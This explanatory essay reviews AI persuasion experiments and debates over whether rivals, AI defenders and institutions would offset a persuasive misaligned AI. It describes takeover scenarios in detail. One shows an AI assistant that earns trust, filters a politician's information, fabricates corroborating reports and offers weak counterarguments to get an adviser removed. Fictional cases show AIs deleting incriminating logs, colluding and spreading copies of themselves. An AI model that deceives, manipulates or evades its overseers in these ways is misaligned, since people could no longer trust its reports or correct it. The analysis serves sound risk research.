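# Counter-persuasion and AI manipulation risk: would rival campaigns, AI defenders and institutions cancel out a persuasive AI?

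## What persuasion experiments measure, and what they leave out

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, today mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe or do. Counter-persuasion is any effort to prevent, answer or reverse another party's persuasion, such as a rival campaign's leaflet, a newspaper's fact-check or a second chatbot that takes the other side. Researchers have measured AI persuasion on its own many times, but they know much less about how much of its effect remains after a capable opponent responds.

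The gap matters for one argument about AI risk in particular. Some people fear that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could use persuasion as part of a takeover, in which it gains control that people cannot take back. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that such a system could sway the people whose job is to audit it. How seriously to take that fear depends partly on who else the auditors are listening to.

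Persuasion is a neutral word here. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) defines it as a "deliberate attempt to influence others' beliefs, attitudes, or behavioral intentions" through communication, which includes honest and fair arguments. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning. For example, a chatbot can persuade someone to support more health spending by quoting real hospital waiting times. If it invents the waiting times instead, it is manipulating the listener, even if they end up with the same opinion.

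### How a persuasion experiment works

A typical experiment begins with a few thousand people from a paid survey site. Each person reads a statement about a policy and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group talks with a persuader who argues for the statement. The control group does something with no persuasive content, such as chatting about a neutral topic. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's. If the averages are 58 for the treatment group and 50 for the control group, the effect is 8 percentage points.

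Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference to the conversation. In large groups, age, party loyalty and stubbornness even out, so the two groups would have given nearly the same average answer if nobody had tried to persuade them. The control group also shows any change caused by answering the same question twice.

An effect of 8 points on such a scale could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, so it doesn't show that 8 people in 100 switched sides. Other researchers measure the percentage of people who support a policy, so each point represents one person in 100. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) did this for a proposal to let undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that a US state charges its residents. Right after a chatbot conversation, support was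 about 13 points higher than among people who had watched an unrelated video. About a month later, the gap was 5 points.

All of these numbers are one-sided effects, meaning how much a message changes opinion, compared with no message, when nobody argues the other side. The net effect is the change that remains after all sides have argued their case. The two can differ a great deal in a contested field, where the audience also hears capable opponents of the persuader.

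### How well AI persuades when nobody argues back

The broadest evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In its three experiments, 42,357 UK adults took part a total of 76,977 times, many of them more than once. The researchers tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and instructed each model to argue for a fixed position. Conversations lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes on average.

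A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved its readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more than the message did. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

The team also varied how the models argued. Tailoring the argument to the listener's personal details, which had worried many commentators, added less than half a point. Providing more information had a larger effect. Models told to present a lot of facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

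Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Across the study, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use information and 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues then used a statistical model to pick out the conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

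The falsehoods seem more like a by-product of volume than the cause of the persuasion. When the team explicitly told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found something similar with a different kind of deceit. A chatbot that passed itself off as human had the same effect as one that admitted to being an AI. A 0–100 scale therefore measures persuasion but not manipulation. Only a check of the transcripts can show whether a 10-point shift came from true statements or invented ones.

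Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies of models released up to early 2025, with 17,422 participants in total, and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Newer models have done better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used the college-fees question to test four models from mid-2025. The chatbots raised support by 20 points on average, and a short campaign video raised it by 13.5, each compared with a group that watched something unrelated.

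But campaign videos are a modest benchmark. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a much harder one in a study first released in June 2026, which covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The human persuaders also included professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and members of the public who had done best in a three-week persuasion tournament. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

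| Human persuaders | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' effect was roughly 13 or 14 points, depending on which experiments one pools. The coached debaters in the last row had spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement of about one point was too small to distinguish from chance.

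The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points, and the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that the advantage probably lies in the volume of information, and they note that their listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

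The experiment's set-up accounted for some of the human persuaders' slowness. The platform blocked copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply, whereas a working campaigner might have answers ready to paste. The finding still matters for counter-persuasion because, if AI wins by saying more in the same time, a human opponent has a disadvantage that training does not seem to remove and that an opposing AI would not share.

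The AI also outperformed people at raising money. In a further experiment, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had collected for that charity for years raised it by less than 7. These effects had largely faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted the listeners again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also could not detect any remaining effect on donations.

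### What "out-persuade" means here

In the experiments in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, each listener met either an AI or a human, who argued for the same position in either case. No debater tried to talk a listener out of what the AI had just said. The experiments therefore lacked the kind of contest that the title suggests and that occurs in the paper's opening examples of elections, trials and rival fundraisers. The AI's lead is the difference between two one-sided effects, measured on different people. The comparison with campaign videos has the same structure.

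That is a sensible way to measure persuasive ability, which is what the researchers set out to do, but it does not show how much of a 13-point shift would remain after a competent reply. The reply might eliminate the shift, reduce it by a third, or come too late to matter.

The experiments also leave out the problem of getting people's attention, which every real persuader faces. Chen and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist John Zaller, note that a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Most studies test only acceptance, because they pay people to sit through the message. Outside the survey, attention is scarce and the effects may be far smaller. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation moved views about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion.

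Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got people to act, for instance by signing a petition. An AI that aims to change what people do, rather than what they think, could therefore be better or worse at it than attitude scores suggest.

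### From a one-sided effect to a net effect

Reach and opposition fit into one simple sum. Suppose that A and B push opinion in opposite directions. Then, averaged over the whole audience:

**Net effect = (share reached by A × A's effect) − (share reached by B × B's effect)**

In a hypothetical example, campaign A's chatbot moves each person it talks to by 10 points and reaches 40% of voters, so average opinion shifts by 4 points if A has no opponent. A rival campaign, B, has a chatbot that moves people 8 points the other way. If it reaches 30% of voters, it cuts the average shift by 2.4 points, to 1.6. If it reaches half of voters, the net effect is zero, even though A's chatbot is still more persuasive. Cancellation is when messages that each work alone have little or no effect together. How often opposing campaigns in real politics come close to it is an empirical question, but the example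 shows why a large one-sided effect need not produce a large change in public opinion.

Next suppose that A's chatbot talks to one person in private, and no rival can see the conversation. A has 100% of the audience and B has none, so the net effect is 10 − 0, or 10 points. B's skill makes no difference, because whether its persuader is worth 8 points or 30, that number is multiplied by zero. One such conversation has a negligible effect across a whole electorate, but it matters if the person is the engineer who decides whether to switch a system off.

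The sum is crude. It treats the two effects as separate, but a warning from B might make people more resistant to A before they hear A, or a rebuttal might fail to dislodge a claim they already believe. It also leaves out timing, although effects that fade within months give an advantage to whoever speaks last before a decision. Finally, it is an average, which hides differences between voters. When A and B cancel, voters who heard only A are still 10 points from where they began, and voters who heard only B are 8 points away in the other direction.

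Even in the private case, B's share may not be zero, because the listener may have heard B's arguments last week or may ask a second chatbot for its opinion that evening. Much of the disagreement about AI manipulation is about what to count in B's share.

Some people think that rival campaigns, journalists, institutions and AI defenders would offset much of what any one persuasive AI could do. AI defenders are AI systems that warn people of manipulation or argue against it on their behalf. Others think a misaligned AI would meet little effective opposition, because it could choose whom to approach and when, and because the defenders might be absent, outmatched or unreliable. Still others object to treating a net effect of zero as good news, because they think competition between AI persuaders does harm whoever wins.

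## The view that rivals and AI defenders would blunt AI persuasion

The optimistic view is that persuasive AI is easy to get, so anyone worried about an opponent's chatbot can use their own to answer the opponent, screen incoming messages or check a claim before acting on it. People who hold this view can accept all the findings of the persuasion experiments, because they expect better AI to increase both sides' effects by similar amounts and leave the difference roughly unchanged.

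### Rival campaigns with the same tools

Elections are the simplest case because the opponents already exist and have money to spend. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, describe an experiment published in *Nature* in which chatbots argued for one of the top two candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots were built on commercial models of the kind any campaign could use.

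The chatbots persuaded voters in both directions. One Trump supporter, after hearing about Kamala Harris's record in California, wrote that she was "starting to look really trustworthy". A voter who leaned towards Harris heard about Trump's campaign promises and conceded, "I should have been more open-minded about Trump." In Canada and Poland, about 1 in 10 voters said the conversation had moved them from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting that candidate, compared with 1 in 25 in the United States. If both campaigns ran such chatbots on similar numbers of voters, many of these conversions should offset each other. This is an inference from conversations in which each chatbot argued for only one candidate.

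Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world because AI can't make people listen. Cancellation between rival campaigns would also produce flat opinion polls, so flat polls alone don't show which explanation is right. Stopping one side's campaign would help tell them apart, because the other side would surge if the campaigns had been cancelling out, but little would change if nobody had been listening.

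### A second opinion on every message

In private conversations, where no rival campaign is present, the optimistic view relies on AI defenders. An AI safety researcher who holds this view worked through such a case with a critic. In it, a friend sends you a moral argument that is new to you and bears on a decision you are about to make. Your AI assistant suspects that a hostile AI has persuaded your friend and is now trying to reach you through them.

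The researcher answered that the assistant should tell you about its suspicion, make sure you understand the risk, and let you decide whether to read the letter and whether to hear the other side as well. The assistant would only need to know that the letter leaves out good counterarguments, or that a different letter could have convinced you of the opposite. It would not need to know who really wrote the argument. The defence would fail if the letter also convinced the assistant and the assistant knew of no counterarguments, but the researcher saw little reason to expect that.

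The critic replied that people fall for bad counterarguments too. A capable assistant can write a persuasive case against almost anything, including things that are true. Its warning that persuasive counterarguments exist would therefore apply to nearly every letter, honest or not, and you would learn very little from it. Reading the counterarguments could also mislead you, even when nobody is attacking you. For example, a friend might rightly urge you to report a safety fault at work, and your assistant, trying to be balanced, might write such a good case for keeping quiet that you change your mind. Friends might also stop sending you arguments if they expected your assistant to talk you out of them.

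The reply fits the results of the contest with champion debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage to how much information it could deploy quickly, and an assistant could do this for the wrong side as well as the right one. Someone who hears two skilful AIs argue opposite sides may therefore end up near their original opinion without being any better informed. That outcome is useful if the original opinion was sound and the aim was only to stop an attacker from changing it, but much less useful to a person who was wrong to begin with, or who had no opinion and needed to form one.

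### Filters and the information bubble

Another AI safety researcher proposed a stronger defence, in which assistants stop most manipulation before anyone reads it. The proposal came up in a discussion of an imagined future where people have coped with AI persuasion but AI alignment fails for other reasons. In that future, people ignore messages from strangers because their own attention is too valuable. Automated systems read most other messages first and report what effect the sender probably intends. Senders put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so attackers face a penalty even if the victim discovers the attack only afterwards.

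The proposal rests on a claim about the offence-defence balance, meaning whether the same capability helps persuaders or the people resisting them more. To manipulate you deliberately, an attacker has to predict that a message will lead you to do something you would not endorse on reflection. If the attacker's AI can predict this from the message, an equally capable defender can too, and can block the message or add a warning. Recognising a manipulative message would therefore take about as much skill as writing one.

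The same critic asked how this differed from sealing oneself in an information bubble with trusted people and trusted AIs. The critic's hard case was an attacker who tells an AI to chat with you in the attacker's name until you adopt some ideology. The AI avoids anything your filter might flag, so every message looks like ordinary conversation about right and wrong.

A filter could compare each message with what its sender would normally say, but it might then block people who had honestly changed their minds. A friend's own AI might warn them that telling you about a surprising conclusion would raise their chance of being blocked. People would learn to say what the filters expect, and moral debate would start to follow the filters' models of people instead of what people think. Mistakes in those models would be hard to correct, because anyone who proposed a correction might look like an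 attacker.

The researcher's answer was to watch the effects of messages and pay less attention to the sender's character. For example, the attacker's AI might draft several natural-sounding replies each time and always send the one that pushes you furthest towards its ideology. No single reply would look suspicious, but after a few rounds the defender would see that the errors are all in the same direction, and could treat further pushes that way with more caution.

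The researcher acknowledged a gap in this defence. The defender sees only the message that arrived, not the drafts the attacker threw away, so it may be unable to tell whether you are moving towards the ideology because of that selection or because the arguments for it are better. The researcher thought this would mostly matter where the right answer depends on things that other people know but you and your AI don't. For deep moral questions, the researcher suggested waiting until the most dangerous period of AI development is over, and until then telling your AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good.

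The researcher worried most about whether people would really wait instead of continuing to argue online. The researcher also expected the most easily manipulated people to lose their influence over the future, at least for a time. The whole problem, in the researcher's view, resembled computer security in that it was solvable in principle, but civilisation might still fail to handle it.

The critic's hard case, a years-long conversation about ethics, is also harder for a defender than some of the cases that matter for takeover. An engineer deciding whether to switch off a system mostly weighs facts, such as test results and logs, which a defender can check. The argument that attack and defence take equal skill is more convincing in the engineer's case, provided that the defender can see what the engineer is being told. Experiments with AI defenders can test part of this.

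### What the 1-in-1,000 estimate counts

The researcher who proposed offering counterarguments also estimated a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that AI persuasion would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The estimate started from a 10% risk from a failure of intent alignment, which is the task of getting an AI to try to do what its user wants. The researcher judged persuasion to be about 100 times less likely to cause a catastrophe. The researcher called these inputs very rough and largely made up for the exercise.

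Part of the reasoning is that three things must all go wrong. People must choose to use AI to persuade others on a large scale instead of enjoying the wealth it brings. AI must be better at persuading than at defending against persuasion, or people must decline to use the defence. The result must be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. The researcher gave no separate probabilities for these steps, but the overall risk depends heavily on them. For example, if each step had a 10% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. At 30% each, it would be 27 in 1,000.

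The number is also unusual in that it covers only catastrophes that solving AI persuasion, and changing nothing else, would have prevented. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 possible futures, AI persuasion does terrible damage and humanity is lost. If 19 of those societies were so bad at working together that some other danger would have destroyed them anyway, only one future counts. The researcher thought such overlap was likely, because a society that fails to deal with AI persuasion is probably failing at other things too.

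The researcher also argued that a similar amount of discussion could make between 10 and 300 other risks look about as plausible as this one. He or she treated the risks as mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. If the risks are about equally likely, each has a probability of at most about 1 in 10 if there are 10 of them, or 1 in 300 if there are 300. This is a useful check on overconfidence, but it has little to do with persuasion in particular and depends on how many comparable risks one believes in.

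The critic put the alignment risk at only one to five times the persuasion risk. With the same 10% for alignment, that implies a persuasion risk of 2% to 10%, or 20 to 100 times the researcher's figure. The exchange dates from the time of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, so neither had seen the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters.

The 1 in 1,000 estimate also doesn't apply to a misaligned AI that uses persuasion to take control. In the estimate, persuasion is a separate problem from misalignment, and the first condition is that people choose to use AI to persuade. A misaligned AI could make that choice itself. If it talked its overseers into leaving it running, solving alignment would have prevented the disaster, so the case seems to belong with the 10%. Read literally, the counting rule could also count the case under persuasion if the AI had no other route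 to power. But the reasons for the low number are about people using AI against one another, so it doesn't measure the chance of AI takeover through manipulation.

### People with AI help against a scheming AI

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman consider an AI with hostile aims of its own. They discuss loss of control in general, and persuasion is a small part of that. They object to the usual comparison with humans playing chess against a superior machine, because in real life the humans can use AI too.

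Their argument depends on how far ahead an AI plans. What they call short-term AI produces work that someone can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. Long-term AI carries out strategies over years, which nobody can judge with confidence until they have played out. They say the relevant contest is between long-term AI and people assisted by short-term AI. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

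Barak and Edelman doubt that the all-AI firm would have a large advantage, because they think intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. In weather forecasting, sophisticated models easily beat simple ones over a few days but lose most of their lead over longer periods. They also cite the Swedish army's entrance examinations, in which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.2 for doctors. They argue that if leading an organisation depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the very top of the range.

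A scheming AI, which hides its aims while pursuing them, therefore could not count on out-planning everyone else. People could use short-term AI to secure their computers, detect misinformation and monitor other AI systems. The essay predicts continued conflict "with all sides aided by advanced technology, but without one system that dominates".

Barak and Edelman were sceptical that greater intelligence would help much with persuasion. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows the limits of being cleverer. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues have made that doubt outdated, at least for adults in conversation. But those results fit the rest of the essay quite well, because a short conversation with a measurable outcome is the kind of short-term task at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. An AI assistant could also supply the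 same speed and volume to the other side.

The essay is less reassuring about a takeover that doesn't need a long, complex strategy. The unpredictability that Barak and Edelman describe would hinder an AI trying to manipulate thousands of officials over a decade, but not one trying to persuade a single engineer in an afternoon. A reader commenting on the essay argues that an AI has to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, whereas the essay has to show that no such strategy exists.

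### What the view has to assume

Opponents can offset most of a persuasive AI's effect only if they have comparable capability. Humans without AI help don't have it, not even champion debaters, so the defence has to include AI. Access to AI may be unequal, however. Myers and Rosenbluth quote a warning from the *Science* study of British voters that more sophisticated models could give a "substantial persuasive advantage to powerful actors". The imbalance could be worse with a misaligned AI, since it might be its developer's most capable model. The only equally capable checkers might then be copies of it, which could collude with it.

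The opponents also need comparable reach. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told Myers and Rosenbluth that outside experiments "it's going to be very hard to persuade people even to engage" with persuasive chatbots. A chatbot sent to rebut them would have the same trouble. An assistant that reads every incoming message would largely avoid this problem, so this view relies heavily on assistants. But people have to install the assistant, leave it switched on and give it access to the right conversations. An engineer testing a new model on a company's internal system may have no second AI in that conversation.

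Finally, rivals and defenders will counter an AI's persuasion only if they want to oppose it. The argument for filters assumes that manipulation leaves the listener worse off, but *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) describes persuasion that doesn't. Binder argues that the easiest way to get someone to act is to find an action that benefits you both, then show them true evidence of the benefit. Binder compares this to a financial market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell shares and earns the difference between the two prices, providing a service that both buyers and sellers value. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding such deals.

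Suppose a misaligned AI offers to take over an overworked engineer's tedious security reviews. The offer is genuine and would save the engineer hours every week. If the engineer asks an honest assistant whether accepting would make their life easier, the truthful answer is yes, and a fact-checker would find no false claim to correct. A rival AI company might make the same offer. But accepting gives the misaligned AI control over the reviews, and the people who bear the risk are not part of the conversation. A defender would object only if it were looking after those people's interests as well as the engineer's.

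## The view that a misaligned AI would meet little effective opposition

Trust earned through useful work is central to the pessimistic view. An overworked engineer, for example, would have more reason to listen to an AI after it had done good security reviews for a few months. People who hold this view expect a misaligned AI to do most of its persuading as a colleague whose help others have come to depend on, where no opponent is listening.

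Rushing (2026) argues this at length in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. Rushing has run role-playing exercises designed by the creators of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which AI systems take control from people. Partway through, players must decide how persuasive the AI systems are. By then the systems outperform people at every remote job and have made AI research 100 times faster, but Rushing thinks most players still underestimate the systems' persuasiveness.

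Rushing expects such an AI to be able to talk most people into something slightly crazy by today's standards, but doubts that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3, or that it would need to. Rushing also deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions: the AI is trying hard to spread particular falsehoods, either because it seeks power or because a foreign state has tampered with its training; its developers cannot easily train this out; different AIs work together; and nobody has taken precautions. The argument covers only what would happen under those conditions, so estimating the probability of a takeover would also require estimating how likely the conditions are.

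### The politician and the adviser

Rushing's main example is a busy politician whose AI assistant tries to turn them against a longtime adviser. The AI tells the politician, in its usual helpful tone, that the adviser is secretly undermining them. More evidence arrives over the following month. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work lately and leaves much of his job to his own AI. A think-tank report fabricated by an AI has compelling graphs that appear to show his foreign policy advice has been consistently wrong. Constituent emails demand action on an issue he said to ignore. Only some come from real people, and an algorithm has amplified them all. When the politician asks the AI for the case against its claim, it gives the weakest counterarguments it can find.

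The politician has good reason to take the AI seriously. It had raised concerns about an infrastructure bill, the politician dismissed them, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then spent hours helping to limit the political damage.

In that episode, the AI takes the first step of the mechanism, which is to earn trust by giving good advice. It can do this for years because it needs to lie only when a lie matters. A long record of accurate advice is strong evidence that the AI is competent, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave in the rare case where its aims conflict with the politician's.

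In the second step, the assistant controls what the politician reads. It accuses the adviser, but it also sorts the mail and summarises the reports, so it can leave out a rebuttal or describe it uncharitably. Rushing suspects, without arguing the point in detail, that much of this persuasion would consist of highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest, so the assistant may hardly need to lie.

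In the third step, the same AI influences the people the politician would normally ask for a second opinion. The chief of staff, the think tank and the constituents all seem to confirm the accusation independently, but their information comes from the AI.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the shared origin matters. Suppose the politician starts with odds of 20 to 1 against the adviser being disloyal, and each of six sources is twice as likely to report disloyalty if it is real. If the sources are independent, the six reports together multiply the odds of disloyalty by 64, raising its probability from just under 5% to about 76%. If all six are repeating one report, the odds only double, and the probability is about 9%. If the AI would have made the accusation whether or not it was true, the probability should not change. A politician who can't see where the reports came from will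 reason as if they were independent.

By the time the politician hears a real counterargument, they have already seen a month of apparent confirmation of the opposite view. They may still feel very uncertain, but people facing a hard decision turn to the adviser that has proved most capable, which in this case is the AI.

### Why this differs from a sales pitch

The politician depends on the AI for much of the working day and usually benefits from believing it, whereas a customer knows that a salesman wants a sale and can walk away. Rushing lists the main influences on what people believe: how useful a source has been before, what the people around them think, what authorities think, how often they hear a claim, whether believing it would make them richer or more powerful, whether it fits their identity, what the evidence is, and how hard they try to find the truth. Several of these favour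 the AI before it has made any argument about the adviser. Rushing thinks only the last is hard to exploit, and expects most officials not to make the effort.

Doubting the AI also slows people down. Rushing expects an official who checks every recommendation to lose out to rivals who trust their AI, and compares this to companies that slow themselves down by putting more constraints on their employees. The argument is plausible for routine work, but it leaves out what a careful official gains by catching a serious error.

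A rival campaign would make little difference in this case. Campaigns try to reach many voters on a question that everyone knows is in dispute, whereas here the opposing party doesn't know there is anything to answer, or might be glad to see a capable adviser go. The adviser has the strongest motive to object, but he may not hear of the accusation until the day he loses his job.

Persuasion experiments provide little evidence for or against this route. In the contest with champion debaters, listeners discussed public policy with a persuader who had never done anything for them. The study of eight weeks of covert persuasion is closer to the adviser case because the influence was slow and hidden. Its small effect should somewhat reduce confidence that slow influence works, although forming a political opinion differs from judging a colleague from reports the listener cannot check.

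### What officials already do

The mechanism requires officials to use AI heavily, and Rushing has evidence that governments are adopting it, though some people expect them to be slow. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. He said that the world's leading models would very soon be on every network in the department, including classified ones. Legislative staff use AI assistants to summarise bills and prepare for debates, and a senior US general has described becoming "really close" with a chatbot. These examples are good evidence that a misaligned AI would have access to decision-makers, but they don't show that officials defer to AI when it contradicts people they trust.

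To assess persuasive skill, Rushing relied on an analysis that found AI about as persuasive as humans. Later results have strengthened that part of the case. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) called the experiments with expert human persuaders "definitive".

A reader of the essay added a British example of officials failing to check evidence. Police banned supporters of an Israeli football club from a match, and their decision cited an earlier visit to the UK by the team that an AI had made up. The AI had no plan to deceive anyone, so the case is evidence of careless checking, not of manipulation. It also gives some support to the optimists, because the invention came to light and the local police chief, who had trusted the evidence, resigned over the affair. But the ban was a national controversy, so many people had reason to check the facts. Few people would have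 the same reason, or the access, to check a private accusation against an adviser.

### Would anyone expose the lie?

Rushing doubts that true claims win out just because they are true, and points to how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. Corrections sometimes fail to reach the people who need them, or reach them without having any effect. Rushing imagines a worker who is about to lose their job because of a politician's false belief and goes to the politician's office to demand a hearing. The politician may treat this as one argument against many and move on.

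The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because the executives profited from the falsehood, whereas the politician loses a good adviser by believing one and would want to know the truth. The comparison does illustrate the problem of delay, because a correction that takes years doesn't help someone who must decide this month.

A second AI, equally capable and equally trusted, is the defence Rushing takes most seriously. It would have to want to expose the first AI's lie, which it might not if the two were colluding, and it would have to be in a position to see the lie and report it. Suppose both conditions hold, and the two AIs contradict each other in front of the politician. Rushing suggests several possible reactions:

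- The politician can't tell whom to believe, accepts that AIs often disagree, and sets up a procedure for getting an answer anyway.
- The politician can't tell whom to believe and becomes more distrustful of AI.
- The politician can't tell whom to believe and begins to rely on one of the two far more than the other.
- The politician realises that the first AI is wrong, and trusts it, or all AIs, less.
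- The politician puts the matter down to the sort of mistake AIs sometimes make, and thinks little more about it.

The politician clearly recognises the lie only in the fourth case, and in the third, the favoured AI could be the liar. Rushing expects people who become distrustful to fall behind those who don't. The most hopeful reaction, in Rushing's view, is the first, which resembles a research programme called AI debate, where two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. The list comes from reflection rather than experiment. Rushing also doesn't estimate how often each reaction would occur, so the list shows that exposure might fail, but not that it usually would.

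The list also leaves out what the politician does about the adviser by default, which decides the outcome if the two AIs cancel out and leave the politician unsure. A politician who dismisses people only on clear proof will keep the adviser, so the AI defending him needs only to create doubt. If the politician removes anybody under suspicion, that AI has to win the argument.

In two fictional scenarios, this difference decides the outcome. In *AI 2027*, safety researchers warn an oversight committee that their company's most advanced AI, Agent-4, may be misaligned. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Its successor becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials, and those who refuse to use it lose out to rivals. A Chinese AI recognises what is happening, but it has its own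 aims and makes a deal with the American AI instead of exposing it.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* is a companion scenario from January 2026 in which the United States has several leading AI companies and a somewhat more competent government. The president orders Agent-4 and a well-behaved rival, Elara-3, to test each other. Officials isolate the copies doing the testing and give them the full memories and logs of both systems. Agent-4 has already deleted the most incriminating records, and it casts doubt on Elara-3 by pointing to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour. Human experts find the results ambiguous, but the president shuts Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

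Elara-3 therefore succeeds without winning the argument, because this government treats serious doubt as a reason to stop, whereas the committee in *AI 2027* treats it as a reason to carry on. The writers chose both endings, so neither is evidence of what a real government would do. The *AI 2027* ending is not wholly reassuring either, because Agent-4 later spreads copies of itself online and appeals directly to foreign leaders, and more than a dozen countries begin to use it.

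Rushing proposes several precautions, some of which would interrupt steps of the mechanism. Governments could place AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies. They could also avoid large shared memories, so that the copy advising the chief of staff can't easily coordinate with the copy advising the politician. This would make the six reports in the earlier calculation somewhat more independent, though copies with the same aims might still tell similar lies. Outside researchers could test models for honesty and publicise their failures, and a company that learned of a lie could retrain its model. Rushing thinks these measures would help but doubts they would be ready in time if AI advanced quickly.

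### The comparison with human advisers

One commenter on the essay pointed out that politicians already depend on experts with agendas. Technical advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. They have quite a bit of influence, but nobody would call them extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause problems of about the same size, except in one case. If issues became too complex for decision-makers to understand, even with help from advisers who disagreed with one another, and the simple default choices became catastrophic, leaders would have to defer to AI on a massive scale.

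Rushing replied that the AI may not need to be especially skilled at persuasion. Most of its influence would come from the trust earned by visibly succeeding at many kinds of work, and from its control over the information people see. A biased human expert can't easily influence many decision-makers at once. The politician being advised also does most of the thinking about whether the expert is right, what the expert stands to gain, and what the expert's critics say. An AI that acts as both executive assistant and chief adviser could take over much of that thinking.

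This answers the historical comparison well, because democracies have coped with biased experts partly by letting them contradict each other in front of someone who could weigh what they said. It also makes the argument depend less on persuasion experiments. If Rushing is right, an AI that scored no better than a canvasser in a nine-minute conversation could still be dangerous as an assistant. But the answer assumes that one AI, or several cooperating ones, would fill all these roles. A politician whose staff used competing products from different companies would be closer to the situation the commenter described.

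The commenter also expected developers to control what their AIs say on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned or conscious. Rushing agreed that they would try but was unsure they would succeed, especially if training had already failed to make the AI honest. Such controls would also miss a lot. For example, a rule about how an AI discusses its own safety might not cover the AI accusing a politician's adviser of disloyalty, even if that adviser was urging the politician to switch the AI off.

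The commenter asked what catastrophe an AI could talk people into that human advisers would not have caused anyway. Rushing had no particular decision in mind, but thought that many individually survivable decisions, possibly including the removal of certain advisers, might add up to a catastrophe.

The commenter eventually accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer on every question of strategy to AIs as capable as those Rushing had in mind, but still thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for the problem, since the danger came from the AI's competence at everything else. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats deference as a distinct problem. It suggests that the first AIs people defer to need not be perfectly aligned or wise, as long as they are good enough to help improve their successors and remain open to human correction. If deference is the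 main danger, a second persuasive AI helps the politician only if there is some way to tell which of the two is trustworthy.

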